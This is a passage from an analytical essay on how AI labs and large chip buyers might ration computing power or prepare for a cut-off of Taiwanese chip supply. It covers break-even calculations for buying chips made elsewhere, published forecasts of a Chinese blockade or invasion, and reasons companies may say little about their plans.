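This example exaggerates the speed. Revenue can rise faster than the use of computers, engineers keep finding ways to get more work out of each chip, and a war over Taiwan would cause many customers to stop buying. A lab could also raise its prices. But the example shows that a lab might have to suspend training within months, even if all its computers still worked.

A lab can switch machines from training to serving customers more easily than it can switch them back, because training a large model takes thousands of closely connected chips at once, while a much smaller group can answer customers' questions. A lab that broke up a training cluster and promised the machines to customers would have trouble reassembling it.

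Anthropic told investors that even a brief shortage of computing power could make it fall behind. In a Taiwan crisis, its rivals would lose their supply of new chips too, so Anthropic's competitive position would depend on who controlled the existing ones. Google would have an advantage because it owns its data centres, and it could stop renting them to competitors if its contracts allowed. A lab that suspended training so it could keep serving customers would have to trust that its rivals were doing the same.

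Choosing among customers would be hard. In the first nine months of 2026, five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and some of them compete with it. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, according to 方. Anthropic could cut them off without breaking a promise, but they could leave as soon as another lab offered them more.

Anthropic's legal form also doesn't determine which customers it would serve first in a shortage. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors could cite that duty to put a hospital ahead of a higher bidder, but the duty doesn't require them to do so.

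The federal government might make some of these choices itself. In RAND's exercise, the industry team ended up asking the government to allocate the chips that American fabs could still make. Anthropic would enter such a process on poor terms with the government. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and in March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that a court later temporarily blocked. A lab with better relations might do better in the allocation, so a lab's contingency planning would include managing its relations with the government.

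The government has already forced Anthropic to cut off customers once. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone until the department lifted the restrictions. The company therefore knows how to withdraw a service quickly. But the suspension freed computing capacity rather than making it scarce, so Anthropic learned little about how to ration it.

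Keeping old chips longer would ease the shortage. Data-centre owners usually retire AI chips that still work, because newer ones do more with the same space and electricity. If there were no newer chips, owners could run the old ones until they broke.

Meta's training of Llama 3 gives a rough idea of how fast that might happen. Over 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia chips, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from failures in the chips' memory.

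(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9% a year

If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, about three-quarters of the fleet would be left after three years (0.91³ ≈ 0.75). The real loss would be smaller, because technicians can fix many faults with a restart or repair and use parts from broken servers to mend others. For the first year or two, the lack of growth would hurt a lab more than the loss of old machines.

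A lab could also retire old models to free computers for newer ones. Anthropic has told investors that it may instead keep older versions of Claude running because of concern for the models' own welfare, which would leave less computing power for its most advanced work. The amount of computing power involved may be small, but in a long shortage Anthropic would have to decide whether to continue that policy.

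No AI lab is known to have published a plan for rationing its computers after the loss of Taiwan. The nearest thing is a list of priorities that Altman posted in August 2025, when demand for the new GPT-5 model exceeded OpenAI's capacity. He put paying ChatGPT users first, followed by businesses that had built products on OpenAI's models, up to the capacity already allocated to them. Free users came third and new business demand last.

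Altman's list shows that a lab can set priorities quickly and tell its customers what they are. But OpenAI expected to double its computing power within about five months, so it was asking people to wait. After a blockade, it could not give such a date. It would also have to decide how much computing power to keep for training, which the list did not cover.

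## Why companies might prepare little, or say little

The biggest chip buyers can afford to prepare for losing Taiwan, and the director of the CIA has described the danger to four of their chief executives. Their visible preparations are mostly orders for chips from Arizona that still need packaging in Taiwan. They may be neglecting the risk, they may be preparing in secret, or they may have concluded that nothing affordable would work.

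These explanations imply different behavior. A company that neglects the risk would skip even cheap measures. A company that hides its plans would take those measures quietly, though its staff might describe them anonymously to a reporter. A company that thinks it can't replace TSMC would still have reason to keep spare chips, because they help in a short crisis.

### The price of chips made elsewhere

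Industry executives told Mickle that American chips cost over 25% more than Taiwanese ones because materials, labour and permits cost more. AMD's Lisa Su put the difference at 5% to 20% for chips made in Arizona. Executives who want subsidies have a reason to quote a high figure. TSMC could also absorb part of the difference. Its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives a gross margin of 62.3% for the fourth quarter of 2025. But while its plants are full, TSMC has little reason to offer discounts.

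Preparing for a crisis costs a company money every quarter and helps only if the crisis comes. Mickle writes that American businesses cared more about quarterly profits than about geopolitical threats. *Chip industry rethinks Taiwan risk but options limited*, iTnews Asia's version of a Reuters story, reports a similar view from an executive at a large foreign chip company. The executive said that China's drills of August 2022 had made the company look harder at future investment in Taiwan, but that withdrawing was not on the table and "business or financial terms" still mattered much more. Weeks after the drills, a Taiwanese minister said that chip companies, including foreign ones, would invest about $210 billion on the island over five years.

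Bill Wiseman, who co-leads McKinsey's semiconductor practice, gave Mickle another reason. He said executives don't act because they think "if we're screwed, everyone else is screwed". This is a consultant's account of other people's thinking, and no executive has said it publicly. But it makes sense for managers whose boards compare them with their competitors. A chief executive who alone pays the premium looks worse than rivals in every ordinary year, while one who doesn't pay it may escape blame if competitors collapse too.

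Wiseman thought the whole industry would have to act together. If all the rivals paid the premium, none would fall behind, and they could pass some of the cost on to customers. Companies would struggle to arrange this themselves, because antitrust law limits what competitors may agree with one another, but a government can do it with a tariff.

### When the premium would pay for itself

A simple example shows how likely a cut-off has to be before the premium is worth paying. Suppose a company spends $40 billion a year on chips from Taiwan and earns $100 billion in profit. It could buy the same chips elsewhere for 25% more, or an extra $10 billion a year. If Taiwan stopped exporting, the company would lose its supply for two years. Assuming profit falls in proportion to lost supply, it would lose all its profit for those two years, or $200 billion.

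The premium pays for itself, on average, once the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds 5%.

10 ÷ 200 = 5%

Buying only part of the supply elsewhere doesn't change this threshold, because the cost and the benefit shrink by the same proportion. A company could lower the threshold by protecting its most profitable products first. If a quarter of its chips produced half of its profit, moving that quarter would cost $2.5 billion a year and protect $100 billion, and the threshold would be 2.5%.

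The yearly chance of a crisis needed to justify preparing depends heavily on a company's profit margins. A company that spent the same $40 billion but earned only $20 billion would need a chance of 25%. At Nvidia's much higher October 2026 margins, a 25% increase in all its production costs would pay for itself at a yearly chance of about 4%, based on gross profit, before expenses such as research. The true threshold is probably even lower, because much of Nvidia's spending goes on memory from South Korea.

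The example assumes that a company without chips would earn nothing, that one with chips would earn its usual profit, and that neither would get any help. The table relaxes those assumptions. The middle column shows how much more the company would earn during the crisis if it had bought its chips elsewhere.

| Change to the example | Advantage over the whole crisis | Break-even yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
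| None | $200 billion | 5% |
| Scarcity doubles the profit of a company that still has chips | $400 billion | 2.5% |
| The government makes up half of any lost profit | $100 billion | 10% |
| A slump halves the profit of a company that still has chips | $100 billion | 10% |
| Both the slump and the government aid | $50 billion | 20% |
| Exports resume after six months | $50 billion | 20% |

The main argument against Wiseman's executives is that if everyone else really were ruined, the one company with chips to sell could charge almost anything for them. But scarcity can also reward companies that have done nothing to prepare. A cloud provider's existing data centres would become more valuable if nobody could build new ones, so it might keep much of its profit without paying any premium. And in RAND's exercise, the industry team asked the government to allocate American-made chips, which would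 take much of the windfall away from whoever had paid for them.

The deeper the recession a Taiwan crisis caused, the weaker the case for preparing would be, because even a company with plenty of chips would have fewer customers. In a 2022 study, McKinsey predicted that the recession would be one of the worst on record.

Companies that expect a government rescue may be counting on financial aid or military protection. Washington has already taken a 10% stake in Intel, a struggling chipmaker. As for military protection, Metrobank's *No place to hide from any China-Taiwan conflict, investors say*, a Reuters analysis, quotes an investor who said TSMC is so big that investors expect the United States to defend Taiwan "strongly". If China expects this too, it may be less likely to attack. But a US defense would do little for chip buyers once fighting started, because a war to save the island would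 also stop exports.

American protection may not come. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) argues that guarding TSMC's plants can't justify American intervention, and warns that TSMC's investment in the United States may come to look like "a large bribe" for protection. No technology executive is known to have said that their company's plans include an American rescue, though anyone counting on one would have good reason not to say so.

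A manager's own incentives may matter more than any of these adjustments. If the chance of a cut-off is exactly 5% a year, the chance that five years pass without one is 77% (0.95⁵). A chief executive who paid the premium for five years would probably leave having spent $50 billion on protection the company never used, even though the decision was a fair bet for shareholders.

### What forecasters expect

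Published estimates fall on both sides of 5%. In mid-November 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2028 at 10%, in response to the question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). On a related question, far fewer forecasters put the chance of a full-scale blockade at 40% before 2030 and 70% before 2035. Spread evenly over the time remaining, these forecasts come to about 5% a year for an invasion and 12% a year for a blockade.

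1 − 0.9^(1 ÷ 2.1) ≈ 5% and 1 − 0.6^(1 ÷ 4.1) ≈ 12%

With a 5% chance each year, an invasion that stopped supply for two years would cost the company in the example an average of $10 billion a year, the same as the premium. A six-month blockade would add an average of $6 billion a year. Because an invasion might begin with a blockade, the two risks overlap and the total is between $10 billion and $16 billion, so on these forecasts the premium is worth paying.

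The other main forecast supports the opposite conclusion. In December 2025, the consensus in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 1% chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months, or about 2% a year. Even if every such event stopped supply for two years, the average loss would be $4 billion a year, well below the premium.

The forecasts may disagree partly because they cover different periods. RAND's covered only the six months to late May 2026, while the Metaculus forecasts run into the years when many people expect the danger to grow. US officials believe an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report based on four unnamed people. Xi's anti-corruption purges have delayed the military's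 preparations, and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. One official said 2028 "becomes pretty sporty" if the governing party wins again.

Experts outside government were less reassured by the purges. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) polled 79 former officials and China specialists in December 2025, and only 13% thought the purges would prevent China from using significant force within two years. About 41% thought the risk of a US-Chinese war over Taiwan in the next three years was higher than a year earlier, and 24% thought it was lower. These answers show whether experts think the risk has risen or fallen, but not how likely they think a war is, so a company can't put them into a calculation.

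An order for new chip capacity placed today would deliver few chips before 2029, so the decision to place one depends on the risk of a crisis from 2029 onward, and a quiet 2027 should give a buyer little reassurance. The best preparation also depends on the type of crisis. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near*, a review of published forecasts from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, describes some form of blockade as the most likely use of force. In a short blockade, a reserve of chips would help more than a new factory.

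Because reasonable estimates run from 2% to more than 12%, a company's refusal to pay the premium is weak evidence that it neglected the risk. Its board could have done this calculation with RAND's figure and sensibly declined. It would be neglect if nobody did the calculation, but the public record doesn't show whether anyone did. A company that declined for that reason would still have reason to take the cheapest precautions, such as deciding in advance who gets the last chips.

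### Motives for silence

Concern about relations with China is the best-documented reason for keeping quiet. The 15 semiconductor executives Reuters interviewed in 2022 gave this reason for asking it not to identify them or their companies, according to iTnews Asia. The executives who came to the 2023 exercise in New York by the back door apparently had the same worry. A company with factories, suppliers or customers in China could lose them if Beijing treated the company's preparations as taking sides.

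Companies nevertheless name Taiwan as a risk in their filings, so they probably fear publishing only their response to it. A tariff lets them avoid the subject. An executive who buys American chips partly out of fear of a blockade can cite the tariff as the reason, which pleases the White House without offending Beijing. If some executives have done this, the public record understates how much Taiwan influenced their purchases. The understatement can only be slight for the years before 2025, when there was no tariff threat to cite and most of the orders had not yet been placed.

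Companies may also say little for legal reasons. A company that told investors it could last six months without supplies from Taiwan might be sued if it lasted only two. An internal study that predicted ruin could become evidence that managers knew more than they disclosed. Lawyers might therefore prefer a vague public warning and few internal records. This motive is plausible, but no company is known to have given it. It would also be a bad reason not to prepare, since a company can keep its plan confidential.

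Publishing some parts of a plan would cause trouble. If customers saw a list of who would get the last chips, those left off it would look for new suppliers. Taiwanese employees might resent an evacuation plan that covered only foreign staff.

TSMC's customers may also keep quiet because TSMC decides how to divide scarce capacity among them, and a customer that announced plans to leave might fear being given lower priority. Neither Apple nor Intel confirmed their reported agreement, even after President Trump had announced it. This is consistent with such a fear, but equally consistent with an unfinished deal.

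There is some evidence that TSMC wouldn't retaliate. Nvidia, its largest customer for AI chips, has Samsung make its LPUs, which are chips specialised for running language models. When an analyst asked about this, C.C. Wei spoke confidently of TSMC's position and said it would pursue every possible business opportunity, according to EMSNow's *TSMC on Terafab*. TSMC also confirmed that it had a project for the next generation of LPUs, so it appears to have responded by competing for the work. But Nvidia is too important for TSMC to punish, and a smaller customer might not get the same treatment.

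Anonymous interviews help test the secrecy explanation, since people who aren't named have much less to fear from Beijing, shareholders or TSMC. The executives who spoke anonymously to Reuters said companies were starting to draft plans and were asking about capacity elsewhere without ordering any. Many of the people Mickle interviewed were also anonymous, and none of them describes a finished plan in the published article. They may have known of plans and kept quiet, or the reporters may have left those plans out. Still, if the big buyers had prepared thoroughly, an insider who disliked the accusation of complacency could have said so anonymously.

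### Whether anything affordable would work

No other manufacturer has enough capacity for sale, at any price, to replace TSMC in making the most advanced chips. Only Intel, Samsung and TSMC still have the ambition and ability to make leading-edge processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC warns of Intel Foundry's growing prowess* (2026). Intel's factories mainly serve Intel, and Samsung's own chip divisions are key customers of its foundry. Samsung's foundry earned $3.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or $13.6 billion at a yearly rate. TSMC plans to spend more than four times that yearly amount on plants and equipment in 2026.

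A new fab takes two to three years to build and, Wei says, another one to two to reach full production, so a plant ordered today would reach that point between late 2029 and late 2031. It would also need suppliers nearby. In Taiwan, hundreds of suppliers are close to the fabs along the western coast, and executives told Reuters that other countries would find it hard to match the efficiency this allows.

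The break-even example therefore overstates the value of paying the premium. It assumes that the extra 25% buys chips made and packaged entirely outside Taiwan, but nobody sells AI chips like that in volume yet. Until companies can package them in Arizona, the premium mostly goes towards protection at the end of the decade.

This explains well why no large buyer could survive an invasion unharmed, but not as well what companies did earlier. A new fab started with the help of a buyer's order after the first White House briefing, in the fall of 2021, would have reached volume production between late 2024 and late 2026. Buyers lack alternatives today partly because they didn't pay for them then. They had reason to doubt that Intel or Samsung could make a good enough chip, but Tesla accepted that risk in 2025.

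Smaller measures can still be useful when there is no full replacement. ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller* raises the question of whether to judge economic security by time to recovery instead of self-sufficiency. In it, Kim, former chief economist of the office that ran the CHIPS Act subsidies, discusses why the act was never meant to end US dependence on Taiwan. Time to recovery is a practical measure for a company because recovering even a month sooner has value.

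Suppose the company in the example could return to normal six months sooner by preparing a version of its chip for another foundry in advance. That would save $50 billion in a crisis, so at a 5% yearly chance of one, the preparation would be worth up to $2.5 billion a year. The company could also keep three months of chips in a warehouse outside Taiwan. They would cost $10 billion to buy and, if interest and lost value came to 10% a year, about $1 billion a year to hold. The reserve would protect $25 billion of profit in a cut-off that lasted at least three months, so it would break even if the yearly chance of such a cut-off were 4%.

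1 ÷ 25 = 4%

Those costs are invented, and building the reserve would mean withholding chips from customers while supply is short. But a company that accepts the Metaculus forecast for a blockade should find a reserve attractive even if it thinks replacing TSMC is hopeless. Nvidia holds less than a month of sales in finished stock, which doesn't suggest that it has reasoned this way.

### Thompson's argument about TSMC

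Ben Thompson, the analyst who writes Stratechery, argued in January 2026 that chip buyers should be worrying about too little capacity at TSMC rather than a Taiwan crisis. TSMC's spending on new capacity was roughly flat after 2021 and fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, just as demand for AI chips took off. By late 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were all telling investors that they could not meet demand. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said cloud providers had told him that the bottleneck was TSMC's chips, not electricity.

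Thompson doesn't think TSMC was foolish. Most of a foundry's costs go into building and equipping its plants, and it can't recover them if demand falls short. Wei said he was "very nervous" about spending $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026 and that careless investment would be "a big disaster". But TSMC's caution moves the risk to its customers, who miss out on revenue if it builds too little capacity to supply them. That loss is easy to overlook because it never appears in their accounts.

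Thompson thinks asking TSMC to build more won't help, because it has already declined to take that risk. Only the threat of losing business to Samsung or Intel would change its mind, so Thompson argues that the big buyers should pay whatever it takes to make one of those two companies a real competitor. As a side effect, the buyers would depend less on Taiwan.

Some later events support him. Apple has turned to Intel and Anthropic has reportedly talked to Samsung, but the shortage explains both moves at least as well as any fear of China.

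But TSMC has also started to spend more. According to Morningstar, it raised its 2026 budget in July by $8 billion, to about $62 billion. That is roughly 50% more than in 2025. Morningstar attributes the increase to cloud providers raising their own budgets for 2027, so demand may have been enough without a strong rival. Competition may also have contributed, since TSMC now calls Intel a formidable competitor. Thompson seems to have softened his view by April. According to a summary, his article *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026) revised his claim that TSMC was investing too little.

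The more serious problem with Thompson's argument is that buyers can end a shortage without reducing their dependence on Taiwan. A commenter on Hacker News suggested that the big technology companies could each pay TSMC $10 billion in advance for guaranteed wafers. That would remove much of TSMC's risk and suit buyers better than waiting years for a rival to catch up. Another commenter replied that TSMC already accepts such payments.

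If that is how the shortage ends, where the new plants are built will depend on TSMC, Taiwan's rules about its newest technology and American tariffs. Some of the money will go to Arizona. But a buyer that only wants more chips has no reason to object if TSMC makes them in Taiwan, where they are cheaper and a generation more advanced. That buyer could solve the problem Thompson describes and still lose even more if a blockade began.
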